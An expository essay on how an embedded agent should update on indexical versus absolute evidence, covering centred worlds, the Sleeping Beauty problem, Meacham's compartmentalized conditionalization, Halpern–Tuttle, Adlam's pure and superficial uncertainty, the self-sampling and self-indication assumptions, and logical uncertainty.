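# Indexical and absolute evidence: how an embedded agent should update its beliefs about the world and about logic

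## Indexical evidence, absolute evidence and logical uncertainty

An agent that is part of the world observes it from one place at one time. What it learns through its sensors has the form "I observe X here and now". Such a sentence is indexical, which means that its truth depends on who says it, where or when. "My sensor sees red", "it is noon" and "I am in Amsterdam" are all indexical. The truth of an absolute sentence depends only on what the world is like, so it is the same for every inhabitant of that world. "The atomic number of lead is 82" is absolute, and so is "at least one robot sees red at some time in the history of the world". Much of what an agent wants to know is absolute, but its evidence is indexical, and philosophers disagree about whether, and by what rule, such evidence should change beliefs about what the world is like.

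The disagreement belongs partly to the philosophy of self-locating belief (belief about who, where or when one is) and partly to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent should reason and choose. The problem arises in agent foundations because real agents are embedded in their environments. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, so his only problem is to find out which one it is. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, is made of the same kind of parts, and cannot store an exact model of it. Because the environment is so much larger than Emmy, it may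 also contain other copies of her, in which case it is not obvious which inputs and outputs are hers.

### Worlds, credences and conditioning

The standard theory of evidence fits Alexei's case. It starts from possible worlds, each a complete way that things might be. *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds. For example, the proposition that there are extraterrestrials is the set of worlds that contain some. To believe a proposition is to believe that one's own world is in the set. An agent's credence in a proposition is its degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. The agent's credences in all the worlds sum to 1, and its credence in a proposition is the sum of its credences in the worlds in that set.

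When evidence E arrives, the agent conditions on it, which means that its new credence in a hypothesis H is its earlier credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) > 0.

*Sleeping beauty and the dynamics of de se beliefs* (Meacham 2008) describes the same operation in two steps. The agent sets the credence of every world incompatible with E to zero, then scales up the credences of the remaining worlds until they sum to 1 again, keeping the ratios between them. In an example from *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs* (Titelbaum 2008), a loudspeaker announces that a fair die has landed on an odd number. Before the announcement, each face has credence 1/6. Afterwards, two, four and six have credence zero, and one, three and five each have credence 1/3.

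Conditioning in this form only eliminates worlds. Once a world has credence 0 or a proposition has credence 1, further conditioning never changes that credence. The procedure also assumes that the evidence determines a set of worlds, since otherwise the agent would not know which worlds to eliminate.

### Why "my sensor sees red" is not a set of worlds

Suppose a world contains three robots with the same design and program, each with a sensor for red light, and red light falls on only one of the sensors. "My sensor sees red" is true when that robot asserts it and false when either of the others does. Its truth depends on which robot asserts it as well as on what the world is like, so the sentence does not pick out a set of worlds.

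An absolute statement cannot express what the robot that sees red has learned about itself. "Some robot's sensor sees red" picks out a set of worlds, but all three robots can accept it, including the two in the dark. "The sensor of robot number two sees red" helps only a robot that knows its own number, and the robots have no internal mark that identifies them. Using a variable X for "whichever robot I am" does not help either, because "X sees red" has no truth value until something fixes X, and fixing it with "there is an X such that" gives "some robot" again. Even a robot that knew exactly which world it inhabits, including which of the three sensors the light strikes, might not know whether that sensor is its own.

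Lewis made the same point with a case of two gods who know which world they live in, and so know every true proposition. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis argued that if they can know every true proposition and still lack knowledge, the knowledge they lack is not propositional.

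A lighter case shows that such knowledge affects action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with an example from the philosopher John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had believed all along that someone was making a mess, and he might even have believed that John Perry was. He stopped to rearrange the sack only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

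Lewis turned another of Perry's examples into a decision problem. Lingens, an amnesiac, knows that he is one of two lost men. One is in a library at Stanford, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library, where the way out is up. Each man may go up or down, which gives four kinds of world, but Lingens has eight possibilities to weigh because he may be either man in each. The world in which both men go down is good for Lingens if he is at Stanford and bad if he is at Widener. Lewis describes these two possibilities as about 3000 miles apart "within a single world", so a theory that attaches credences and values only to worlds cannot distinguish them.

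Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that explaining an action ever requires a special first-person belief. If Mike's trousers are on fire, Mike and his friend can both believe that Mike's trousers are on fire and both want Mike to roll on the ground. Mike rolls and his friend does not, because only Mike can make Mike roll. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports doubts about whether this works for every action, and adds that human beings might need first-person beliefs even if some conceivable agent did not. Their objection has less force for a question about evidence. A robot that wonders whether red light is falling on its own sensor is uncertain about something, and a theory of credence has to represent that uncertainty whatever part it plays in the robot's behaviour.

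### Centred worlds

Lewis's remedy was to divide possible worlds more finely into centred worlds, each of which is a possible world with an individual and a time marked in it. He traced the idea to W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat running from a dog towards a roof. In a world with many similar cats, one may be safe on a roof while another is in a dog's jaws, and the cat can hardly both want and fear that world. It can, however, want the centred worlds in which the marked cat is on a roof and fear those in which the marked cat is in the jaws.

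At any one moment, the world with three robots gives three centred worlds, one per robot, and "my sensor sees red" is true only at the one whose marked robot has light on its sensor. An indexical sentence can therefore be true at some centres of a world and false at others. Absolute sentences are a special case, since a non-indexical proposition that holds at one centre of a world holds at every centre of that world (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026, *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*).

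There are other ways to represent indexical beliefs. Perry left propositions as they were and complicated the relation between believer and proposition. Lewis thought this worked as well as his own proposal but was less simple. A more recent suggestion gives indexical sentences a separate logic, with the values "here" and "absent" in place of true and false. Centred worlds remain the usual framework, largely because they let an agent assign credences to indexical and absolute sentences on a single scale.

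After introducing centred worlds, Lewis asked how decision theory changes when they replace ordinary possible worlds, and answered "very little". On his view, the agent spreads its credence over the larger space and everything else stays the same. This seems right for an agent's credences at a single moment, but it fails when the agent has to update its credences from one moment to the next.

### Certainties that must be lost

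Another of Perry's characters, a professor, knows that his department meets at noon. At 11:30 he is certain that it is not now noon. At noon he ought to be certain that it is, but conditioning cannot make him certain of it. If his credence in "it is now noon" is 0, then his credence in "it is now noon and E" is also 0 for any E, and dividing 0 by P(E) gives 0 again. In Meacham's version, someone watching an accurate clock is certain at 9:00 that it is 9:00. If she updates as Lewis proposed, she must still be certain that it is 9:00 when the clock reads 9:01.

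Titelbaum shows that the problem can also affect beliefs unrelated to the time. Olga wakes to find her clock blinking 6 a.m., a sign that it reset during the night, though she is sure it is off by no more than a few hours. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to find it blinking 2 p.m. At the earlier waking, she was certain that "the clock now reads 2 p.m." was false, so if she conditions on it now, she divides by zero and all her new credences are undefined.

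Lewis conceded in a 1996 footnote that the matter took more work than he had supposed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now broadly agree that the rule needs amending or supplementing, whichever theory of belief one holds. The same goes for Richard Jeffrey's more general rule, which lets experience change an agent's credence without making the agent certain.

One common repair is to stop deriving new credences from earlier ones. Instead, the agent has a fixed set of initial credences over centred worlds, those it ought to have with no evidence at all, and at each moment it conditions these on its total present evidence. Meacham calls them hypothetical priors, and Dogramaci and colleagues use the term ur-prior. At 9:01 the clock-watcher returns to her initial credences and rules out every centre at which the clock does not read 9:01, so her earlier certainty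 that it was 9:00 causes no problem. But this rule alone does not ensure that her credences at one minute fit with those at the next. Suppose she thinks worlds A and B equally likely at 9:00, when she is considering one centre in each. A minute later she is considering two different centres, both at 9:01. Unless some further principle makes the initial credences of the new pair equal as well, her opinion about A and B may change merely because a minute has passed. Meacham calls principles that rule this out continuity principles.

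Titelbaum's own repair restricts conditioning to sentences whose truth values do not change in the meantime. Olga can describe her present moment as "the second time I wake". Her credence that it is now afternoon should then equal her earlier credence that it would be afternoon at her second waking, conditional on the clock reading 2 p.m. at that waking. This is the right answer, and she can reach it because she has an absolute description that she is certain fits only the present moment. The hard cases are those in which the agent has no such description.

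### Two examples with robots, and Sleeping Beauty

Two small examples isolate the difficulty. In both, the robots have the same design, and each knows the whole set-up but not which robot it is. Before looking, each robot assigns a credence of 1/2 to each of the two worlds in its example.

| Example | World | Robots in it | Robots that see red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of robots | A | 3 | 1 |
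| | B | 3 | 2 |
| Different numbers of robots | C | 1 | 1 |
| | D | 3 | 3 |

A robot sees red and asks which world it is in. The sentence "some robot sees red" is true in all four worlds, so it rules out none of them. The observation does rule out two of the three centres in A and one of the three in B, but none in C or D. A and B have the same population but differ in the share of robots that see red, whereas in C and D every robot sees red and the population differs. The two pairs are worth considering separately because a rule that seems reasonable for A and B may have surprising results for C and D.

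The best-known case of this kind involves several moments in one person's life instead of several robots. *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) brought it to the attention of philosophers. Robert Stalnaker named it, having learned of such examples from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they send her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows all this in advance. When she first wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

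When Beauty wakes, she may be in any of three situations: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, or Tuesday after tails. The two that follow tails belong to the same possible world and differ only in which day it is. They also feel the same to her, so she cannot identify the present with a description like Olga's "the second time I wake". The drug is not needed, since, as Elga notes, it is enough that Beauty believes the researchers are running the experiment as described.

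Elga uses "new information" only for evidence that rules out possible worlds. Beauty receives none in this sense when she wakes on Monday, because she already knew she would be woken then. Elga concluded that centred worlds raise at least one new question about how a rational agent ought to update her beliefs over time, whereas Lewis had said that they change "very little".

Many philosophers have felt that an agent who gains no absolute information should not change its mind about the world. Titelbaum named this idea the relevance-limiting thesis in order to argue against it. The thesis says that learning only where one is in the world can never make it rational to change one's credences about what the world is like. It does not apply to someone who also learns an absolute fact. In one of Titelbaum's examples, a passenger who learns in mid-flight that it is 6 p.m. also learns that the plane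 lands after 6 p.m., which is an absolute fact, and she may reasonably grow more confident that the airline serves dinner on this flight. The thesis does apply to another of Titelbaum's characters, who sits at home in the dark with the phone unplugged, watching a film she knows by heart. Each minute she learns that a little more time has passed, and it would be odd if this alone changed her opinion about anything else.

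The thesis seems almost too obvious to state in the case of the film, because the passage of time there gives her no reason to treat one world differently from another. In the robot examples, and in Beauty's, the rival worlds contain different numbers of centres at which the agent could be having exactly this experience. The two sides dispute whether that difference is itself a reason to shift credence between the worlds.

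### Uncertainty about logic

All these agents are ignorant of the world or of their place in it, but they know everything that follows from what they believe. Philosophers call this logical omniscience, and the possible-worlds framework assumes it. Lewis observed that 2 + 2 = 4 and 123 + 456 = 579 both hold at every world, so a theory whose propositions are sets of worlds cannot distinguish believing one from believing the other. He admitted that he did not know how to treat ignorance of such matters and set it aside. Centred worlds do not solve the problem, because a truth of arithmetic holds at every centre of every world and so always has credence 1.

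No embedded agent is logically omniscient. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might have the exact mathematical description of its universe and still be unable to work out most of the consequences. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, gives the example of a reasoner who knows a programming language and a program but not what the program outputs. Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, stress that the probabilities involved measure how unsure one is of sentences whose truth values one has not calculated, and do not describe random variables.

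The difference can be seen by comparing a photon fired at a half-silvered mirror, which reflects it with probability 1/2 and otherwise lets it through, with the question of whether some digit of pi is even or odd. *Logical Induction* (2016) uses the 87,653rd digit, but a computer can find that one at once, so the 10^100th, which is far beyond any digit yet computed, is a better example. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* recommends a credence of roughly 10% that this digit is a 7, given that the known digits of pi tend to be evenly spread. By the same reasoning, the credence that it is even should be about 1/2, the same as for the photon being reflected.

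The probabilities are the same in both cases, but the kind of uncertainty is different. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the photon takes both paths, each in its own branch of the universe. An experimenter who has not yet looked is unsure which branch she is in, so her uncertainty is indexical. On an interpretation with a single outcome, she has ordinary uncertainty about which possible world is actual. The digit of pi has the same parity in every branch and every possible world, and the other parity is impossible, though nobody yet knows which parity it has. Someone with enough time could work out the digit by thought alone, whereas the experimenter must look at a detector to learn about the photon.

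To test whether the difference matters, people often replace the coin in a story such as Beauty's with a logical coin, which is an uncomputed fact of this kind. The contrast is not entirely clean, because an embedded agent seldom works out a distant digit by pure thought. It reads the answer on a machine's display or hears it from someone else, so its evidence is again something it observes here and now. Let φ be the sentence "the 10^100th digit of pi is even". If φ is true, it is true in every world. The sentence "I have been shown φ", or Obs(φ), is indexical, and its truth depends on what the machine or informant would have shown in other circumstances.

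This raises three questions. Does indexical evidence bear on what the world is like, or can only absolute sentences do so? Formal models of embedded agents have to specify what an agent observes and where in the world each observation occurs, so how do they treat indexical evidence? And when an agent learns the answer to a logical question that it could not work out itself, should it condition on φ, on Obs(φ), or on some other sentence?

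## The view that learning where you are cannot change your beliefs about the world

The case for the relevance-limiting thesis starts from the fact that conditioning works by ruling out worlds. An agent cannot rule out any world by learning only where it is, so it has no reason to move credence from one world to another. Titelbaum rejects the thesis because he thinks Sleeping Beauty is a counterexample.

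Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, defends the thesis on physicalist grounds. Suppose someone tells you every physical fact about several brains that will exist in different places at noon, and at noon you find that you are a particular one of them. You already knew what each brain would experience, so you have learned nothing about the physical world. To deny this, you would have to add a non-physical fact, such as an immaterial self that entered one brain and not another. Even that would not help if the other brains were conscious too, because none of them could tell whether it was the one the self had entered.

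Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, reaches the thesis from a different premise, time-slice rationality, which is the view that what you ought to believe now depends on your present evidence and not on what you believed earlier. He argues that anyone who accepts this view should hold that essentially indexical information is never relevant to non-indexical matters. Schwarz, in *Posts on: Self Location*, draws nearly the opposite connection in the case of Beauty. He thinks 1/2 is the most plausible answer if rationality ties present beliefs to earlier ones, and that the answer is 1/3 if it does not. So philosophers who agree about time-slice rationality may still disagree about the thesis.

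### Compartmentalized conditionalization

The thesis only says what should stay the same. Meacham supplies a full rule for updating that obeys it, which he calls compartmentalized conditionalization. The agent begins with hypothetical priors over all centres, and the prior of a world is the sum of the priors of its centres. On receiving evidence E, the agent takes three steps:

1. It removes every centre at which E is false, and with them any world that has no centres left.
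2. It rescales the credences of the remaining worlds so that they sum to 1, keeping the ratios between the worlds' original priors.
3. It divides each world's credence among that world's remaining centres, keeping the ratios between those centres' priors.

If hp stands for the hypothetical priors, the new credence in a surviving world w is

P_new(w) = hp(w) / (sum of hp(v) over every world v with at least one centre where E is true).

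A world therefore keeps its full weight as long as the evidence leaves at least one of its centres. Meacham calls the usual way of conditioning the priors on E centred conditionalization. It pools the centres of all worlds and rescales the credences of those that remain. Suppose two worlds have two centres each, every centre has credence 1/4, and the evidence rules out one centre in the first world. Under centred conditionalization, the three remaining centres get 1/3 each, so the first world drops from 1/2 to 1/3. Under Meacham's rule, the first world stays at 1/2, so its one remaining centre gets credence 1/2.

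The rule implies a principle that Dogramaci and colleagues call Evidence Irrelevance. For any non-indexical proposition Q and any total experience e, the probability of Q given "I have e" equals the probability of Q given "somebody has e".

Both robot examples are now easy to solve. Seeing red rules out none of the four worlds, so a robot that sees red keeps its earlier credences in them. The table assumes that the robots within a world have equal priors.

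| World | Robots that see red | Credence in the world after seeing red | Credence in being each robot that sees red |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 1 of 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 3 of 3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

Meacham's main argument for the rule is that it keeps the clock-watcher's opinion about two worlds steady without a continuity principle. Her opinion depends on the priors of the worlds themselves, which never change, so the passing of a minute cannot affect it.

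He also argues that letting extra centres raise a world's credence leads to absurd results. You might have some tiny credence that someone is constantly building brains in vats with exactly your experiences. Each new brain adds a centre to the worlds where this is happening. On Elga's treatment of such cases, your credence in those worlds rises with every brain and converges to 1, however low it started, and you also become certain that you are one of the brains. Under Meacham's rule, adding centres to a world does not change its credence.

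### The Halpern and Tuttle approach

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle published a closely related method in 1993, seven years before Elga's paper, and Halpern applies it to Beauty in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (2018). The method describes a system by its runs, which are complete histories of how the system might develop. A point is a run together with a time, so runs correspond to possible worlds and points to centred worlds. At each point the agent has a local state, which contains all the information available to it. The agent cannot tell apart points at which it has the same local state, and these points form its information set.

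This approach first assigns probabilities to runs. If an agent's current information set is I, its credence that it is on run r is the probability of r given that the actual run passes through I. When a run passes through I more than once, Halpern and Tuttle decline to say how to divide its probability among its points in I. Meacham does divide it, but the two methods agree on the probabilities of the runs, or worlds. Adlam points out that any method of this form implies the relevance-limiting thesis.

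Halpern contrasts this with a method that generalises Elga's reasoning, which gives every point in I the full probability of its run and then rescales. The two methods give the same answers exactly when every possible run has the same number of points in I, which is always true if the agent knows the time. Halpern concludes that Beauty's difficulty comes from not knowing the time and has little to do with her amnesia. The same problem would arise for someone who forgets nothing but cannot feel time passing, and who must wait one round if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails.

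He also proves that under the Halpern and Tuttle method, agents who never forget update their credences in runs by ordinary conditioning. This can fail under the Elga method. For example, Beauty's credence in heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 when she wakes, although she was certain beforehand that she would wake. The change is much larger if the coin has a 99% chance of heads and tails means 9,900 wakings instead of one. By Elga's argument, Beauty should then be about 99% sure of tails when she wakes.

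### The double-halfer answer

In the original problem there is one heads world and one tails world, each with probability 1/2. Both contain a waking, so Beauty's credence in heads is still 1/2 when she wakes. If she then learns that it is Monday, she rules out the Tuesday centre but not the tails world itself, so her credence in heads remains 1/2. Philosophers call this the double-halfer position. In a later paper on the problem, Lewis accepted that her credence is 1/2 when she wakes, but not that it remains 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday.

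| Credence in heads | On waking | After learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Meacham | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, waking Beauty gives 1/2 to Monday after heads and, if she divides her credence in tails equally, 1/4 each to Monday and Tuesday after tails. Her credence in heads given that it is Monday is then (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3. Yet when she learns that it is Monday, she adopts a credence of 1/2 in heads.

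Halpern replies that the probability of heads given that it is Monday need not equal the probability of heads given that Beauty learns that it is Monday. In the original story she never learns the day. If one adds runs in which she does, his method gives heads a probability of 1/2 in those runs, while in the runs where she learns nothing, the probability of heads given Monday remains 2/3. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, also argues that a position of this kind only appears to violate conditioning. According to the blog post *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, he counts five situations instead of three, because Beauty is at a different centre after learning that it is Monday than she was before, whether the coin landed heads or tails. Her credences before and after belong to different centres, so they do not contradict each other. This makes the position consistent,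 but it means Beauty can no longer use her conditional credences as agents ordinarily do, to work out what to believe if the condition turns out to hold.

On this view, Beauty's conditional credences can also differ from the known chances. The researchers could wait until Monday night to toss the coin, since they wake Beauty on Monday either way. Supposing that it is Monday, she would then be 2/3 confident that a fair coin, not yet tossed, will land heads. Dogramaci and colleagues prove that an agent's initial credences must violate Evidence Irrelevance if they give every centre some probability and match the chances, both overall and on the supposition that the toss is still to come. A double-halfer can answer that Beauty's credence matches the chance once she actually knows that it is Monday.

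Bets do not decide between 1/2 and 1/3 either. If Beauty wins a dollar for each correct answer, she does better to say "tails", because she wins twice if the coin lands tails. If the experiment pays only once, she has no reason to prefer either answer. Halpern describes a set of bets that someone who answers 1/2 would consider individually fair, but that together lose $5 however the coin lands. Another set does the same to someone who answers 1/3. In one set, the bets made on waking pay out at every waking, and in the other they pay out once per experiment.

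### Pure and superficial uncertainty

Meacham's third step presupposes a proper way to divide a world's credence among its centres. Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* (2024) that rationality never requires any particular division. Her argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty about location.

Uncertainty is superficially self-locating if each centre one might occupy belongs to a different possible world. Adlam's example is waking on a day when she has set no alarm and wondering what time it is. She wakes at only one time that morning in any one world, so she wakes at seven and at eight in different worlds. Biological processes determine when she wakes, and her credences should reflect what she knows about them. Another person could hold the same credences about when she woke.

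Uncertainty is purely self-locating if the centres a person is unsure between all belong to the same world. Adlam's example, taken from Elga, is a man who believes he is Dr Evil and receives a credible message that an exact duplicate of Dr Evil, with the same experiences, now exists. There are physical facts about both Dr Evil and the duplicate, but no physical process put this man in one body or the other, so his credences have no such process to reflect. An onlooker who knows all the facts has no corresponding uncertainty.

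The uncertainty is pure only if the people you might be have indistinguishable experiences. Adlam imagines two copies of a person, one with blue hair and one with green, neither of whom has looked in a mirror. If one dye stings the eyes, the copy it affects can ask, "What colour hair does the copy with sore eyes have?" That question has different answers in different possible worlds, so her uncertainty is now superficial.

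Adlam's case against any required division of credence has a practical part and an epistemic part. Adlam's 2026 summary, *Questioning Self-Location*, illustrates both with seven duplicates whose hair is dyed the colours of the rainbow. Each bets on her own hair colour. If she wants the duplicates to win as much as possible in total, she should bet as if the seven colours were equally likely. If she learns that the red-haired duplicate will die before spending her winnings, she may prefer to help only the other six, and should then bet as if red were impossible. Adlam concludes that in such cases the credences merely reflect how much the bettor cares about each duplicate.

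Adlam argues that once the duplicate has decided whom she wants to benefit, no further evidence about the world bears on her credences. Bets are often a poor guide to belief, but the duplicate's case differs from ordinary ones. A man with no use for money after his death may bet as though he were certain to survive an operation, without believing it, but he can still consult survival statistics to find out how likely he is to survive.

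The epistemic part concerns the principle of indifference, which would give the seven duplicates equal credence because nothing favours any of them. Adlam compares this to Bertrand's paradox. Someone who knows nothing about a die could divide the outcomes into six faces or into "one" and "not one", and indifference then makes the chance of a one either 1/6 or 1/2. For a die we can settle on six outcomes because experience and the symmetry of the throw both support it. No process like a throw assigns a person to one of the duplicates, so we can't appeal to that kind of symmetry.

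On Adlam's view, an agent may therefore update its pure self-locating credences in any way that keeps them probabilistically consistent, while evidence still constrains its superficially self-locating ones. There may be a right way to distribute credence over possible worlds, but each agent is free to divide a world's credence among its centres. Sleeping Beauty's uncertainty mixes the two kinds. Adlam thinks her view supports the double-halfer answer, though she says so only in a footnote.

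For example, if a robot in A or B divides its credence in each world evenly among the robots there, the pooled rule lowers its credence in A from 1/2 to 1/3 when it sees red. If it had instead put 4/5 of its credence in A on being the robot in the light, the same rule would raise its credence in A to 6/11. If both divisions are permissible, as Adlam holds, the robot's opinion about the world would rest on an arbitrary choice. Meacham's second step prevents this, because how the robot divides its credence within a world does not affect its credence in that world.

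Work from 2026 is divided on Adlam's premise. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) ends by doubting that anyone can derive rationally compelling probabilities for the simulation hypothesis or the cosmological multiverse, which is close to her view. Dogramaci and colleagues instead assume that for every centre there is a rational probability of occupying it. They also discuss several possible reasons for giving less credence to centres whose occupants are massively deceived. One is that nobody could inquire into anything without trusting that they themselves are not deceived. If any of these reasons is good, rationality constrains how a person divides credence among duplicates when some of them are hallucinating. Adlam would allow the person to favour the undeceived duplicates but would not require it.

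### Where location seems informative

The first robot example is the hardest for the thesis to accommodate. A larger share of the robots see red in B than in A, so seeing red looks like evidence for B. An outsider who picked a robot at random and found that it saw red would raise their credence in B from 1/2 to 2/3. The robot would do the same under two well-known rules that often give different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, it reasons as if it were drawn at random from the observers that exist. Under the self-indication assumption, it weights worlds by how many observers in them it could be. Under Meacham's rule, a robot that sees red would keep its credence in B at 1/2, even if there were a million robots, with only one in the light in A and all but one in the light in B.

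A defender can reply with Adlam's distinction. The outsider's inference is sound because a random process selected the robot, but no process selected which robot I am. When a suitable process exists, Meacham's rule gives the expected answer. If the robots are numbered one to three and chance decides which sensors are lit, A and B each divide into three equally likely worlds. A robot that knows it is number two and sees red can rule out the two A-worlds and the one B-world in which its sensor is unlit. That leaves one A-world and two B-worlds, so its credence in B rises to 2/3.

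This reply creates a new difficulty if the robot sees red before it knows its number. All six worlds contain some robot that sees red, so the robot's credence in B is 1/2. If it then reads "two" on its number plate, its credence in B rises to 2/3 by the calculation just given. By symmetry, the same happens if it reads "one" or "three". The robot can therefore foresee that reading the plate will raise its credence in B whatever the number is, but under the rule it cannot raise that credence now.

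Meacham found the same pattern in a variant of Sleeping Beauty. After tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on one day and a white room on the other; after heads, she wakes only once, and a second coin decides the colour of her room. Before she opens her eyes, her credence in heads is 1/2. When she sees black, she rules out the heads worlds with a white room but none of the tails worlds, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. Seeing white has the same effect. Halpern's theorem about conditioning does not apply to her because it covers only agents who never forget, and by Tuesday she has forgotten Monday's room.

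Meacham generalises the problem by imagining strange worlds in which scientists create a brain in a vat for every experience you might have in the next second. Whatever you experience rules out most normal worlds but none of these strange ones, so your credence in the strange worlds grows. He replies that this happens only because the example compares strange worlds that fit every experience with normal worlds that each fit one. He says people like us consider a wider range of strange worlds, and our experience rules out many of those too. He also thinks a world rarely contains two centres that its occupant could not tell apart. His reply is less reassuring if the universe may be so large that somebody in it has every possible experience.

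*The Noonday Argument* (Lacki 2021) proposes a different way to keep indexical facts from deciding between physical theories. It responds to the Doomsday Argument. In the best-known form of that argument, we are unlikely to live near the beginning of human history, so there are probably not vastly more humans still to come. In Lacki's parable, a teacher argues instead that we are unlikely to live near the exact middle. About 109 billion people have been born so far, so the teacher concludes with 95% confidence that the number yet to be born is not between 98 and 119 billion. That conclusion is compatible with trillions of future people, or with none.

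Lacki calls his own framework fine graining with auxiliary indexicals. Its physical hypotheses are very specific and contain no indexical terms. The agent evaluates them provisionally from each location it might occupy, and its indexical credences only weight these evaluations. In the case of the numbered robots, the agent would ask what seeing red shows if it is number one, number two or number three. Each evaluation gives B a credence of 2/3, so the weights make no difference, and seeing the number plate does not make the credence jump. In the Doomsday argument, short and long histories both contain a 109-billionth human, so that person's birth rank favours neither. Lacki accepts that the argument can work for an external observer, as reasoning from random selection works for the outsider who picks a robot.

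Meacham's rule and Lacki's framework both treat indexical information separately. Schwarz objects that theories of this kind treat indexical evidence as a special case, when all sensory evidence is indexical. He argues that this is so because a photoreceptor responds the same way to light wherever and whenever the light strikes it. Even a robot that reads its own number plate receives evidence of the form "the plate in front of me says two".

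## The view that conditioning on indexical evidence does change beliefs about the world

If Schwarz is right, the obvious alternative is to handle "I observe X" like any other evidence and ask how probable it is in each world. For a world w, conditioning then gives

P(w | I observe X) = P(w) × P(I observe X | w) / K,

where K is the sum of P(v) × P(I observe X | v) over every world v. A world's new credence is therefore proportional to its prior credence times the probability that I would observe X in that world.

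The difficulty is in the last factor, because an absolute description of a world does not mention which observer is me. To get a probability for "I observe X" from the description, an agent has to add up its probabilities of being each observer who observes X:

P(I observe X | w) = sum of P(I am i | w) over every observer i in w who observes X.

So the agent needs a rule for who it might be. Adlam would object that rationality supplies no such rule. People who update on indexical evidence think it does, and most adopt either the self-sampling assumption (SSA) or the self-indication assumption (SIA).

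### Two rules for who I might be

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay on indexical evidence and evidential decision theory (EDT), derives both rules from one calculation. The probability that I am observer i in world w is the probability that I exist in w, times the probability that I am i given that I exist in w. Suppose w has N observers, n of whom observe X. If nothing singles out any of them as me, then given that I exist in w, I have a 1/N probability of being each observer and an n/N probability of being one who observes X. This leaves the probability that I exist in w to be specified.

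One answer is that I was certain to exist in any world that has observers, so P(I observe X | w) is n/N. This is SSA, under which I reason as if I were drawn at random from the observers in some reference class. Another answer is that my chance of existing is proportional to N. Multiplying that chance by n/N cancels the N, so P(I observe X | w) is proportional to n. This is SIA, which weights each world by the number of observers in it who could be me.

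In *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*, Isaacs, Hawthorne and Sanford Russell (2022) express these rules and Meacham's as factors. The agent multiplies each world's prior by its factor and then rescales. The factors for the robots that see red are as follows.

| Rule | Factor | A | B | Credence in B | C | D | Credence in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meacham | 1 if n is at least 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
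| SSA | n/N | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| SIA | n | 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |

A and B both contain three robots, so dividing by N makes no difference, and SSA and SIA give the same answer as the outsider who picks a robot at random. Isaacs and colleagues discuss almost the same case, adapted from Ruth Weintraub, in which a coin toss decides whether one or two of three people see a red light. They think someone who sees red should clearly consider it twice as likely that two people see red as that only one does, and that Meacham's rule faces a serious objection because it does not allow this.

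A robot that follows SIA already has a credence of 3/4 in D before it looks at the light. Seeing red doesn't change that credence, because every robot in C and D sees red. The prior of 1/2 has to be the robot's credence before it takes its own existence into account. A robot that knows it exists and still thinks C and D equally likely has already rejected SIA.

### "This planet has life" and "some planet has life"

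Both rules presuppose that "I observe X" can be stronger evidence than "someone observes X". In *Your existence is informative*, Katja Grace argues for this without relying on either rule. In her example, you know how many planets there are but not how readily life forms on them, and you notice that your own planet has life. An associate of Grace's held that you should condition only on "some planet has life". She replies that evidence works by excluding possibilities, and that "this planet has life" excludes one that "some planet has life" leaves open, in which this planet is barren and another has life.

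Suppose there are two planets, and each has life with probability 1/2, independently of the other. Learning that some planet has life rules out only the case in which both are barren, so the probability that both have life becomes 1/3. Learning that the planet on the left has life rules out two of the four cases, so that probability becomes 1/2.

The planets in Grace's example have no distinguishing features, however, so it is unclear which planet in another possible world counts as "this planet". We could stipulate that it is a planet with life in every world that has any. "This planet has life" and "some planet has life" would then exclude the same worlds. Grace answers that under this stipulation you no longer know that you are on "this planet". You might be on the other one, which has life only when both do, so your evidence is still stronger than "some planet has life". The same goes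 for people. Either someone else could have existed when you did not, or you define "yourself" as something that always exists, and then you cannot be sure that you are "yourself".

One reader complained that Grace sometimes uses "this planet" as the name of a fixed object and sometimes to mean whichever planet the speaker is on. Isaacs and colleagues show why that matters with the example of Roger, who lives in Universe One but cannot tell which universe he is in. Roger says "let α be my universe". He does not know that α refers to Universe One, so he may know the chance that Universe One has life and still not know what prior probability to give "α has life".

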